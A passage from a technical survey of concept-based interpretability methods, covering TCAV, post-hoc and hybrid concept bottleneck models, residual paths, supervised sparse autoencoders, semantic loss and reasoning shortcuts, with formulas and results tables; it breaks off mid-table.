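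Averaging does not help if the classifier's direction is wrong in the same way every time. Suppose a layer has two activations, where the first is stripes plus background brightness and the second is background brightness alone. A good classifier detects stripes by subtracting the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding stripes to a photograph moves the activations along (1, 0). If the class score increases with the second activation and does not depend on the first, stripes have no influence on it, yet the derivative along (1, −1) is negative for every image. The TCAV score is then 0, which an analyst would read as a strong negative influence. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports this kind of failure in experiments with artificial birds. When the model did not use an attribute, the score should have been 0.5, but the usual directions could give arbitrary scores.

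A simple alternative is to subtract the average activations of the random images from those of the striped images. In the example, this gives (1, 0) if the backgrounds are equally bright in both sets. The classifier's direction still detects stripes better, so the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to detect an attribute or test its influence.

TCAV costs no accuracy, since the network does not change. For the same reason, it gives experts no way to correct what it finds.

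### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

A post-hoc CBM uses attribute directions to build a new classifier on top of a finished network. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, learned each direction vⱼ from 50 pairs of images with and without the attribute. The attribute's value for an image with activations h is

cⱼ = (h · vⱼ) / ‖vⱼ‖²,

and a sparse linear layer then learns to predict the class from these values. The original network stays frozen. Only the linear layer needs class labels, and the attribute images can come from another dataset. Alternatively, CLIP can supply the directions from the attributes' names, though Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that it is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil".

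The next table compares the original networks with their post-hoc CBMs. The measure is accuracy, except for the two skin datasets, where it is the area under the ROC curve.

| Task | Original network | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.701 | 0.520 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.612 | 0.588 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 0.963 | 0.947 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 0.821 | 0.736 |

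The loss in performance ranges from slight to severe. On one of the two skin datasets, performance fell from 0.821 with the original model to 0.736 with a post-hoc CBM using eight attributes, which is too large a drop to support Yuksekgonul and colleagues' claim that the two match on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, replacing 170 labelled attributes with 527 named ones raised accuracy from 0.520 to 0.600. A residual path from the activations to the class recovers most of the remaining loss. On the bird dataset, an ordinary CBM needed about 20 times as many attribute labels as the post-hoc CBM to reach similar accuracy.

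Good class accuracy is weak evidence that the attributes are meaningful, however. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned directions with random ones, which have no meaning. On CIFAR-100, several well-known post-hoc methods did only marginally better than the same number of random directions. Each random direction gives a random mixture of the activations, and with enough of these the linear layer can undo the mixing, as in the chest example.

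Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested directions learned from images other than those being classified, since the option to do this is the method's main attraction. The task was to classify simple synthetic objects by shape, color and texture. Directions learned from abstract patterns identified attributes with 98% accuracy on the patterns but only 77% on the objects. The trained second stage still classified every object correctly, so the classification accuracy did not reveal the attribute errors. When the researchers replaced this stage with the correct rule from attributes to classes, accuracy fell to 21%. With directions learned from the objects themselves, the same rule made no errors.

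An analyst can check for this risk without labelling any attributes on the task images. If a simple classifier can easily separate the activations of the two image collections, the directions will probably transfer badly. In the synthetic task, this measure correlated above 0.9 with the loss of attribute accuracy. But even perfect examples can't add an attribute that the frozen network does not encode. For example, if the network's training removed the difference between two kinds of streak in a lesion, the dermatologist's labels can't restore it.

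### Matching attributes to existing neurons

A table of class attributes can also guide a network that is already trained. *Choose Your Neuron* (Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2018) measures how important each neuron in a layer is to a class by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the neuron's activation. It then learns a linear map from the attributes of a class to these importances. For a bird species without any photographs, the map predicts each neuron's importance from the species' description, and training adjusts the species' output weights to match these predictions. The method, NIWT, accepts captions as well as attributes, and a second map, from importances to attributes, is used to name neurons.

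NIWT improved on earlier methods for recognizing new classes alongside known ones on CUB and AwA2. The names it gives neurons are less certain, because the rank correlation between predicted and actual importances was only 0.2 to 0.5 for classes held out from fitting the map. The method also works with one description per class, so it can't use knowledge about a particular image, such as that the bird's crown is out of view.

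### Comparing the methods

None of these methods has a term in its training loss for a rule that relates two attributes or for a judgement of which attributes should matter. These limits are shared, so the last column lists only other kinds of knowledge that each method cannot accept.

| Method | Labels for the attributes | Works on a finished network? | Cost in class accuracy | Other knowledge it cannot accept |
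|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Every attribute on the training images | Only with retraining | None on knees; 2 to 7 points on birds | Attributes that have a name but no labels |
| Concept whitening | Positive examples, from any dataset | Yes, with one further pass of training | At most 0.6 points on scenes | Labels of "absent"; the fact that two attributes go together |
| CEM | Every attribute on the training images | Only with retraining | None in the published tests | What the extra numbers in a vector should mean |
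| Post-hoc CBM | About 50 image pairs per attribute, or names alone | Yes; it adds a new linear layer | 2 to 18 points on CIFAR and birds | Attributes that the network does not encode |
| TCAV | A few dozen examples, plus random images | Yes, without any change | None | Any correction to the network |
| NIWT | One description per class | Yes; it adds weights for new classes | Not comparable, since it adds classes | Labels on individual images |

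## Combining listed attributes with discovered ones

Experts can often name some of the attributes that matter, but not all of them. A dermatologist may list eight signs of melanoma and still recognize some lesions by an overall look that she can't put into words. Instead of using only her list or discovering every attribute from data, a classifier can learn the eight signs from labels and use additional unlabelled capacity for the rest. In experiments, the extra capacity usually raises accuracy, but it seldom produces attributes that an expert would recognize, and it can make the labelled attributes irrelevant to the prediction.

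### Training both kinds together

CBM-AUC, which Sawada and Nakamura (2022) introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, joins a CBM to a SENN. Some entries of its attribute list c(x) have labels and the others are discovered. The class score is SENN's weighted sum θ(x) · c(x) over both kinds, with weights that depend on the image. Training minimizes

L = Σᵢ [L_class(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + αL_match(xᵢ) + βL_stable(xᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_attr(cⱼ(xᵢ), aᵢⱼ)],

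where aᵢⱼ is the label of photograph i for attribute j, and the last sum covers only the labelled attributes.

The first and last terms are the loss of a jointly trained CBM. L_stable is SENN's penalty on weights that change abruptly, but measured against changes in the activations h(x) of a pretrained network instead of changes in the pixels. On CUB, this shrinks the matrix of derivatives to 1.4% of its former size. L_match replaces SENN's decoder. A small network, the discriminator, receives the attribute values of one photograph and the activations h of either the same photograph or a different one, and learns to output 1 if the photographs are the same and 0 if they differ. It can do this only if the attribute values carry information about the photograph. Sawada and Nakamura made these changes because the original SENN, which has to reconstruct the whole image, would not run on photographs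 of this size.

With 112 labelled and 144 discovered attributes, CBM-AUC got the species wrong for 17.7% of the CUB photographs, compared with 19.9% for a CBM. The attribute error fell from 0.031 to 0.028. The species error is close to the 17.5% that Koh and colleagues reported for a network without attribute labels, so the discovered attributes recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to the bottleneck. Using only 16 discovered attributes gave most of the gain, with a species error of 18.3%.

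CBM-AUC's improvement over the CBM may not be due entirely to the discovered attributes, because CBM-AUC also computes its weights for each photograph with a three-layer network, whereas the CBM uses the same weights for every photograph. Sawada and Nakamura's modified SENN, with 256 discovered attributes and no attribute labels, had a species error of 19.1%, slightly lower than the CBM's. Because CBM-AUC's weights vary, a labelled attribute has no fixed effect on a species' score. Parekh and colleagues had found that SENN's accuracy on sketches hardly changed when they shuffled its attribute values. The same test would show how far CBM-AUC's predictions depend on its attributes, but Sawada and Nakamura did not run it.

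### Replacing labelled attributes with discovered ones

Sawada and Nakamura's second experiment is more informative about partial knowledge. They kept the total at 112 attributes but replaced randomly chosen labelled ones with discovered ones. For comparison, they trained CBMs on the remaining labelled attributes alone. For each human attribute, they then found the model attribute that correlated with it best, and averaged the squared correlations.

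As the list got shorter, the CBM's species error rose sharply, while CBM-AUC's changed only slightly. But the average correlation fell about as much for CBM-AUC as for the CBM. If the discovered attributes had taken over the meaning of the missing ones, CBM-AUC's correlation would have stayed about the same. The labels therefore mattered more than accuracy alone would suggest.

The network may still have had all the information in the removed attributes despite this result. Suppose the experimenters remove "striped chest" and "warm-colored chest", which are independent and equally common in this example, and two discovered attributes settle on their sum and difference, as in the earlier chest example. Each mixture then has a squared correlation of 0.5 with each original, so the average for the pair falls from 1 to 0.5 although no information is lost. The measure does show that no single attribute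 represents stripes any more. The loss does not favor the birder's attributes over the mixtures, because only the labelled attributes have a term that refers to human labels.

Sawada and Nakamura also tested CBM-AUC on frames from driving videos, with four possible actions (such as "stop") and 21 labelled attributes (such as "traffic light is green"). Adding nine discovered attributes raised F1 for the actions from 0.661 to 0.704 and for the labelled attributes from 0.412 to 0.522. They also drew saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an attribute's value. The maps for labelled attributes such as "traffic light is red" highlighted sensible regions. Those for discovered attributes covered several things, in one case a traffic sign, the signals and the cars ahead. Sawada and Nakamura call separating such mixtures an open problem.

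Much of the labelled attributes' quality came from the pretrained network underneath, an object detector trained on road scenes. When Sawada and Nakamura replaced it with a general image classifier, attribute F1 fell from 0.522 to 0.31 and the saliency maps no longer matched the attributes' names. This drop is larger than the gain from the discovered attributes. The detector had learned from boxes people drew around objects, which are also a form of prior knowledge.

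### Residual paths around the attributes

Another way to add capacity is to leave the attributes alone and give the classifier a second route from the image to the class, called a residual path. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this in the hybrid version of their post-hoc CBM. Let h be the frozen network's activations, V the matrix whose rows are the attribute directions, and w the weights on the attribute values. The class score becomes

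s = w · (Vh) + u · h,

where u holds the weights of the residual path.

If w and u were trained together without further constraints, w could take any value, because for any weights v on the activations, choosing u = v − Vᵀw gives s = v · h whatever w is. Suppose the activation h₁ is the value of "striped chest" and has weight 2, while the residual path computes −2h₁ + 3h₂. The score is then 3h₂, and stripes have no effect on it. With h₂ = 0.5, a striped bird (h₁ = 1) gets 2 from its stripes and −0.5 from the residual path, for a total of 1.5. A plain bird (h₁ = 0) gets 0 and 1.5, for the same total. Yet the explanation of the striped bird lists stripes as strong evidence for the species. If a birder sees that the stripes are only shadow and sets their value to 0, the score drops to −0.5, although a plain bird with the same h₂ scores 1.5.

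Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid the arbitrary weights by training w first and then freezing it, so that the residual path fits only what the attributes leave unexplained. On CIFAR-100, the residual path raised accuracy from 0.520 to 0.680, close to the original network's 0.701. On the ISIC skin lesions, it raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.736 to 0.801, compared with 0.821 for the original. They compared predictions with and without the residual path and found that it mostly corrected mistakes and left confident predictions alone. They concede that it may dominate when the list is insufficient. On CIFAR-100, the model classified at least 16 of every 100 photographs correctly only because of the residual path, and the attributes do not explain those predictions.

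The residual path also doesn't help a person correct the classifier. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested the hybrid on datasets where corrections to ordinary post-hoc CBMs had worked poorly. The residual path improved accuracy slightly but did not significantly change how fast accuracy rose with the number of corrected attributes. This is expected, because the path takes only h as input, so its output stays the same when someone changes an attribute value.

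### Measuring dependence on the residual path

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat CBM-AUC, CEMs and hybrid post-hoc CBMs as versions of one model. It predicts attributes c and some extra information z from the image, and then predicts the class from both:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z),

where the sum runs over all values of c and z.

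The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images that keep their predicted class when the extra information is switched off. This is done by replacing p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image, such as its average over the training set. A score of 60% means that 40% of predictions change without z. For 1,000 test images, the paper's statistical bound gives a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, not the 2 points in its worked example.

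A simple second stage does not guarantee a good score. Debot and Marra give the example of a linear layer with one extra unit that encodes the class itself. A reader can see exactly how the layer computes the prediction, but the prediction does not depend on the attributes.

A linear second stage may need an extra unit even when the list of attributes is complete. Suppose that birds of one species have exactly one of two attributes, a striped chest (a1) or a warm-colored chest (a2). No weighted sum of a1 and a2 equals 1 for birds with exactly one of the attributes and 0 for the others. Adding a unit z that is 1 when both attributes are present and 0 otherwise solves this, because a1 + a2 − 2z gives the right values. The extra unit compensates for a second stage that cannot express the rule, but adds no knowledge about the bird. A small decision tree could express the rule without it. Before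 asking experts for more attributes, a designer can check for this problem by training a more flexible second stage on the true attribute values.

Debot and Marra also penalize the difference between the predictions with and without z. They report that existing models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on z, and that the penalty substantially reduced this dependence and made corrections more effective. The designer has to choose how much accuracy to give up for these benefits.

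### Corrections that reach the residual

A penalty on the extra information has an obvious drawback when the list really is incomplete, because the classifier then needs that information. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep it and try to make the classifier respond to corrections anyway. Their Res-SCBM predicts a joint bell-shaped distribution over the logits of the listed attributes and of some unnamed residual units. When a person corrects the attributes' logits from their predicted means μ_c to z_c, the expected logits of the residual units change from μ_r to

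μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c),

where Σ_cc holds the covariances among the attributes and Σ_rc those between residual units and attributes. For example, take one attribute with variance 1 and one residual unit whose covariance with it is 0.6. If a birder's correction moves the attribute's logit from −2 to 2, the residual unit's expected logit rises by 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. With a covariance of zero, it would not move.

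The training loss also includes the class prediction error after all listed attributes are set to their true values. To test the method on short lists, Marcou and colleagues cut CUB's attributes from 112 to 22 and AwA2's from 85 to 9. The table gives class accuracy before any corrections. A hard CBM passes on only rounded attribute values, so it cannot use information beyond the list.

| Model | CUB, 22 attributes | AwA2, 9 attributes |
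|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| CEM | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM without the correction term | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Res-SCBM | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true attributes | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The residual units recover the accuracy lost with short attribute lists. The correction term makes little difference to accuracy before anyone corrects attributes, but a large difference afterward. On CUB, Res-SCBM with 20 residual units responded to corrections even without the term. With 500 units and no correction term, correcting more attributes left class accuracy almost unchanged. The attribute predictions were about as good as in the other versions, so the classifier had stopped relying on them. With the correction term, correcting attributes raised accuracy strongly for both sizes.

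These are the clearest results on how spare capacity can make a list of attributes irrelevant, and on how to prevent it. The size of the benefit on CUB is less certain, because part of it may again come from what CUB's voted labels reveal about the species. The 22 true attributes alone are enough to identify 85% of the birds, far more than any of the networks identify from the photograph. Marcou and colleagues also note that the covariances within a single image can be small even when attributes and residual units vary together across images, and a correction then hardly affects the residual units.

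### Giving the residual names

If a residual path contains something that experts have a word for, one could try to find the word. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) starts with a list of named attributes, represented by CLIP's text vectors, and adds a set of unnamed, trainable vectors. Each training batch has two steps. The first trains the weights on the named attributes without using the unnamed vectors. The second freezes those weights and trains the unnamed vectors to reduce the remaining error.

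The method then converts the unnamed vectors into named attributes one at a time. It removes one of them and adds a new vector to the named part. Training adjusts this vector to improve the classification and, through the penalty

L_sim = 1 − (average cosine similarity to the M nearest candidate vectors),

pulls it towards the vectors of words in a large bank of candidates. The bank consists of nouns and adjectives from descriptions of images. The process repeats until no unnamed vector is left. Shang and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier CBMs on several of their seven datasets, and about the same accuracy as opaque models.

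An expert could supply the bank, which requires only words and no labels. But a vector close to the word "spotted" does not necessarily respond to spots. *Explain via Any Concept* (2024) describes another automatic search for missing attributes that shows this risk. For the yellow-breasted chat, a songbird, the first attributes it added included "tree" from one bank and "melodious song" from another. A tree in the background may well help identify the species, though it isn't part of the bird. A photograph cannot contain a song, so the vector with that name must be measuring something else that helps the classification. The paper suggests that such finds could inspire experts to discover new knowledge. A birder who checked them would notice that "melodious song" is the wrong name, but would still not know what the vector measures.

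### Robots with a missing foot shape

For real photographs, nobody knows all the relevant attributes, so it is hard to tell why a model has failed to recover a missing one. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore built a dataset of cartoon robots classified by a known rule. Each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent", depending on the shape or presence of its body parts. Pointy and flat feet each come in five subtypes, but the rule distinguishes only pointy feet from flat ones.

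The training images contain six of the ten subtypes and the test images all ten. Skirzyński and colleagues compared five sets of attributes:

- the seven attributes in the true rule, including "pointy feet";
- the 12 attributes that annotators would list from the training images, with the six visible foot subtypes in place of "pointy feet" (the paper calls this set "discovered", but people name and label the attributes);
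- the same 12 attributes with labels from CLIP;
- 12 attributes that a language model chose;
- 12 single words that CLIP ranked highest.

In the second set, a robot with an unfamiliar kind of foot has the value 0 for all six foot attributes. These attributes therefore can't represent whether its feet are pointy, and correcting their values can't help because they are already right. With every attribute corrected, the CBM classified 92% of robots with familiar feet correctly, but 77% of those with unfamiliar feet. With the true attributes, the figures were 93% and 91%.

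Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three models that pass on information beyond the listed attributes and could in principle recover the foot shape: the CEM, ProbCBM (which represents each attribute by a probability distribution over vectors) and ECBM (which learns to predict attributes and classes jointly). The table gives accuracy before corrections and after someone sets all uncertain attributes to their true values. An ordinary network reached 88%.

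| Attribute set | CBM | CEM | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% | 86.8% → 90.2% | 87.3% → 91.0% |
| Annotators' list | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% | 86.1% → 86.1% | 74.0% → 84.3% |
| Labels from CLIP | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% | 82.1% → 73.8% | 83.8% → 72.9% |
| Language model's list | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% | 83.0% → 68.7% | 84.5% → 70.5% |
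| CLIP's words | 74.2% → 68.4% | 83.8% → 83.7% | 84.9% → 71.2% | 85.4% → 72.7% |

With the complete list, the plain CBM ends up ahead of the three more complicated models. With the annotators' list, no model beats the ordinary network, even after perfect corrections. Because the missing attribute is known, Skirzyński and colleagues could trace each failure to its cause.

The CEM's vectors contain the foot shape. A simple classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet recovered it with 99% accuracy. But when the classifier was trained on robots with familiar feet instead, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones varied between 30% and 90%. The vectors encode pointy feet differently for the two groups, so a second stage trained only on the familiar ones cannot use the information reliably.

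Correcting an attribute in ProbCBM discards information. The correction replaces the vector computed from the image with a learned one for "present" or "absent". If the attribute detector cannot recognize an attribute, these two learned vectors are almost identical. The correction then provides little information about the attribute but still deletes whatever else the image-based vector contained. After corrections to at most three attributes, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.3%.

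ECBM uses the same encoding of the image to predict both the attributes and the class. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained it without the attribute terms in its loss, its accuracy rose by 8 points. Learning an incomplete list of attributes had made the encoding worse for predicting the class.

With the three automated sets, replacing predicted attribute values with the true ones made most models less accurate. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 had a similar effect, so the models had relied on information leaked through the unrounded values.

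The robots are much simpler than birds or skin lesions, and the benchmark did not include CBM-AUC or Res-SCBM, so it cannot show that recovery is impossible. It does show that passing on more information from the image is not enough. The annotators' list also failed in an instructive way, because its foot attributes were too specific. A person who had recorded that three of the subtypes are pointy and three are flat would have supplied the missing attribute without looking at a single further image. (The numbers are for illustration, since the split among the six familiar subtypes could be different.)

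### Sparse autoencoders with reserved units

In an SAE, one can reserve a few units for known attributes and leave thousands of others free. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, did this for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Their attributes are relations that a question can ask about, such as a person's birth city or employer. They first train an ordinary SAE on the activations of one layer and then continue with the loss

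L = L_SAE + λ₁CE(softmax(z_named), relation) + λ₂‖corr(z_named, z_free)‖² + λ₃CE(softmax(V(z_named)), answer),

where CE is the cross-entropy. L_SAE is the usual reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The second term trains the reserved unit for the right relation to be the most active. The third penalizes correlation between reserved and free units, so a free unit whose correlation with a reserved one is 0.8 adds 0.64. The last trains a small network V to predict the answer to the question from the reserved units alone.

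The data are questions about 1,000 invented people and six relations. In the sixth layer, the unit for the correct relation was the most active of the six for every test question in familiar wording and for 91% of those in new wording. To test whether the units influence GPT-2's output, Yang and colleagues added α times a different relation's direction to the activations. With α = 2, the model switched to the correct answer for the new relation in 85% of cases. For example, a question about a birth date got the answer "Wesleyan University" when they strengthened the university unit. With α = 10, success fell to 23%, but most of the wrong answers were still the right kind of answer, such as an incorrect field of study.

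Yang and colleagues also report that an ordinary SAE spreads each relation over hundreds or thousands of units, while AlignSAE uses about one. Their measure is exp(−Σ Bₖ log Bₖ), where Bₖ is unit k's share of the average activation for a relation. It equals 1 if one unit has all the activation and 100 if a hundred units share it equally. But they define it over only the six reserved units, so AlignSAE could not have scored above six. The measure also doesn't show whether any of the 10,000 free units respond to the relation.

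Their ablation is better evidence on this point. Without the penalty on correlation, the right reserved unit was still the most active for 69% of questions in new wording, but attempts to change the answer succeeded only 5% of the time. Presumably the free units carried the same information, so changing the reserved one had little effect. With the penalty, the reserved units control the output much better. However, the penalty also discourages free units from representing attributes that naturally occur with the reserved ones, such as a head color that correlates with wing color.

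AlignSAE would need a change to handle bird attributes. The softmax in its second term assumes that exactly one relation applies to each question, but a bird can have both a striped chest and a hooked bill. A separate yes-or-no loss for each attribute would fix this. The experiments are also small. All use GPT-2, with 20 relations in the harder task and 91 in a preliminary test. The paper notes that the one-to-one match results from the training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organizes the information.

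*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has no free units. Each known attribute has a block of ten numbers, which are zero for examples without the attribute and take the same learned values for all examples with it. A linear decoder uses these blocks to reconstruct the embedding of a text prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Because the learned values are fixed and the decoder is linear, each attribute present adds one fixed vector to the embedding, so the method amounts to a linear regression of the embeddings on the attributes.

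The method needs about 1,500 prompts and 12 minutes of training on one graphics processor. El Harzli and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves, so labeling the attributes required no extra work. They then swapped dark hair for blond in combinations that the training prompts did not contain. The hair color changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, though other parts of the image sometimes changed too. They say hair color may be an easy case. The method is useful for editing, but its basic form has no encoder, so it cannot detect whether a new image contains an attribute. The reconstruction also omits anything outside the list, so experts who know only some of the attributes cannot use the method to discover the rest.

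### Are SAEs the right place for known attributes?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in the opinion paper *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are better at finding attributes that nobody has specified than at working with known ones. They observe that in each of the negative results on SAEs they collected, the researchers had named the attribute beforehand. In one study, a classifier on the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B did at least as well on 113 detection tasks as a classifier on SAE units, even when labels were scarce or noisy. In another, prompting a model or training it further controlled its output better than changing SAE units did.

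Part of the explanation for detection is that an SAE computes its units from the activations, so the units cannot contain more information about an attribute than the activations do. This fits Klotz and colleagues' results on birds, where linear classifiers trained with labels matched the human attributes much better than SAE units did. The argument also applies to AlignSAE's reserved units. Each is little more than a linear classifier, since it computes a weighted sum of the activations and sets negative results to zero. The case is less clear for control, because in Yang and colleagues' harder task, changing the reserved units altered answers more successfully than using the directions of a linear classifier, even though that classifier recognized the relations almost perfectly. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results with known attributes have been improving.

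The positive results they cite involve questions such as which attributes of a headline predict how many people click on it. An editor knows what "surprise" means but may not know that it predicts clicks. A dermatologist whose list is incomplete is in a similar position, which suggests dividing the work. She labels the signs she can name and trains ordinary classifiers for them, then searches for SAE units that predict the remaining errors. If a unit shows a real sign, she can name it and label it, and she can reject the others.

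This approach needs discovered attributes that do not change with every training run. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic about this than earlier researchers who studied SAEs with different random starts. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the units in 4,000-unit SAEs had matches in every larger SAE, and pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their units. Under their theory, SAEs recover the most common attributes first and add rarer ones as they get larger. If this holds for images, expert labels would be most useful for rare attributes, such as an unusual sign of disease, which a small SAE would miss.

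### A language model with known and discovered attributes

The largest published model of this mixed kind is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the model rebuilds its internal state before each prediction as a sum of labelled attributes, attributes it discovers in training, and a residual. The output layer is linear, so each attribute's contribution to a prediction is an exact number that a user can inspect or change. The model has about 33,000 labelled attributes and 100,000 discovered ones, according to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*.

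No group of experts could label 33,000 attributes in more than a trillion tokens of text, so Guide Labs built an automated pipeline. It tags passages, merges the tags into a list of attributes (such as "gradient descent" or "Mediterranean cuisine"), and trains a model to label the rest of the text. Steerling-8B shows that the mixed design works at scale, but its labelled attributes come from AI systems and can share those systems' systematic errors.

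Guide Labs trained families of models with and without the attribute module over a thousandfold range of computation. The module made predictions slightly worse, but the gap did not grow as the models got larger. On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6, compared with 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B, which used about twice the computation, and 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B, which used about 16 times as much. Both LLaMA models are old, and these scores are weaker evidence of the module's effect than the comparison of models trained with and without it.

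A prediction can be broken down exactly into contributions and still be hard to understand, because the residual is one of the contributions and could be the largest. Guide Labs therefore measures the share of each prediction that comes through the attributes, and reports that this share rises as the models grow. It argues for building attributes in during training instead of looking for them afterwards, partly because unlabelled attributes are ambiguous. Labels remove this ambiguity for 33,000 attributes, but a person still has to interpret the 100,000 discovered ones.

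## Building in known relations between attributes

Some attributes are related. A bird's crown that is solid red is never also solid blue, and a bird with a black crown often has a black throat. The usual losses for CBMs, CEMs and concept whitening have no term for such relations, so the network must infer them from examples. Designers can supply them by penalizing attribute values that break a rule, restricting which attributes may influence one another and each class, or copying a whole catalogue of expert knowledge into the network's connections.

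### Penalizing broken rules

A rule such as "the crown is exactly one of red, blue and green" is true or false of yes-or-no attributes, but a network outputs probabilities. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, connect the two with the semantic loss

L = −log Σ Π pⱼ^cⱼ (1 − pⱼ)^(1−cⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of attribute j, the product runs over the attributes, and the sum runs over all combinations of values c that satisfy the rule. If we drew each attribute at random with its predicted probability, the sum would be the chance that the result obeys the rule.

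Suppose the network gives red, blue and green the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Three combinations satisfy the rule:

- only red, with probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336;
- only blue, with probability 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096;
- only green, with probability 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056.

The probabilities of the combinations in which exactly one attribute is true add up to 0.488, so the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that sum, is 0.72. With attribute probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the sum is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. Training multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual loss. This loss needs no labels, so training can also use unlabelled photographs.

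The semantic loss is the same however a rule is written, unlike the loss in older methods that replace "and" and "or" with arithmetic operations. Computing it directly becomes slow because the number of combinations doubles with every attribute. Xu and colleagues therefore convert the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications. For "exactly one of n", the time then grows only in proportion to n, but some rules still take a lot of computation.

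The first experiments applied the rule to classes, requiring each picture to belong to exactly one. With 100 labelled handwritten digits and the rest unlabelled, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. On pictures of clothing, it raised accuracy from 69.5% to 86.7%. When every digit had a label, the loss made no difference, because the network's predictions already satisfied the rule. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions, which uses no logic, reached 96.3% on the digits, so most of the semantic loss's gain there came from pushing the network towards confident predictions.

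The benefit of adding logic is clearer when the rules are more complicated. In one task, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest path through a small grid. The semantic loss raised the share of outputs that formed a valid path from 7% to 70%, and the share that were entirely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on individual edges fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. If attributes behave like these edges, a birder would likely see fewer contradictory explanations with such a penalty, but not necessarily more accurate attribute values.

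One can also enforce a rule at prediction time by choosing the most probable combination that satisfies it. *DomiKnowS* (Rajaby Faghihi, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a software library that can apply the same rules during training or at prediction time. In extracting people, organizations and their relations from text, the two methods that used rules during training did no better than ordinary training, while enforcing the rules at prediction time added 1.3 points. On a question-answering task, penalizing rule violations during training raised accuracy from 74.2% to 76.6%, enforcing the rules at prediction time raised it to 79.1%, and doing both raised it to 80.4%.

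Both approaches can handle an incomplete set of rules, since attributes that no rule mentions are unaffected, but wrong rules are more harmful. Suppose a bird's crown is both red and green, and the network correctly gives these colors a probability of 0.9 each and blue 0.05. The semantic loss for a one-color rule is then 1.76, so it pushes the network away from the right answer. Attribute labels can outweigh this push if the weight on the rule is small. If the rule is enforced at prediction time, the classifier can never report both colors, even if the labels include both.

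### Correct rules with wrong meanings

In the crown example, the semantic loss would also be 0.20 if the network gave blue a probability of 0.9 for a red crown. The rule treats the three colors alike, so a network could match the three names to the colors in any of six ways without breaking it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the labelled pictures prevented this. But many systems that reason with rules train only on class labels and have to infer the attributes.

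*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a network can learn the wrong attributes and still predict every class label correctly. A self-driving car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. The network estimates the attributes "red light" and "pedestrian", and the rule turns them into "stop" or "go". Suppose the network labels every red light as a pedestrian and every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops for either and drives on when there is neither, so the training loss is as low as it can be. More scenes of the same kind would not reveal the swap. But if an ambulance reuses these attributes with a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency, it will fail to stop for pedestrians in an emergency.

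Solutions like this are reasoning shortcuts, and Marconato and colleagues derive a way to count them. Let g be the true attribute values in a scene, α a function that gives the network's values for them, and β the rule. The number of solutions is the number of functions α for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the data.

One of these is the intended solution, and the rest are shortcuts. The count includes only solutions that always assign the same values to the same true attributes. It also assumes that the list of attributes is correct, that the image determines their values, and that the true attributes determine the class.

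The car can face four kinds of scene. The empty road must get the values "no red light, no pedestrian", because any other values would make the car stop. Each of the other three scenes can get any of the three combinations that make the car stop. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts. The following table gives the same count for the remedies that Marconato and colleagues analyze.

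| Additional information or constraint | Solutions left | Is the swap still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Yes |
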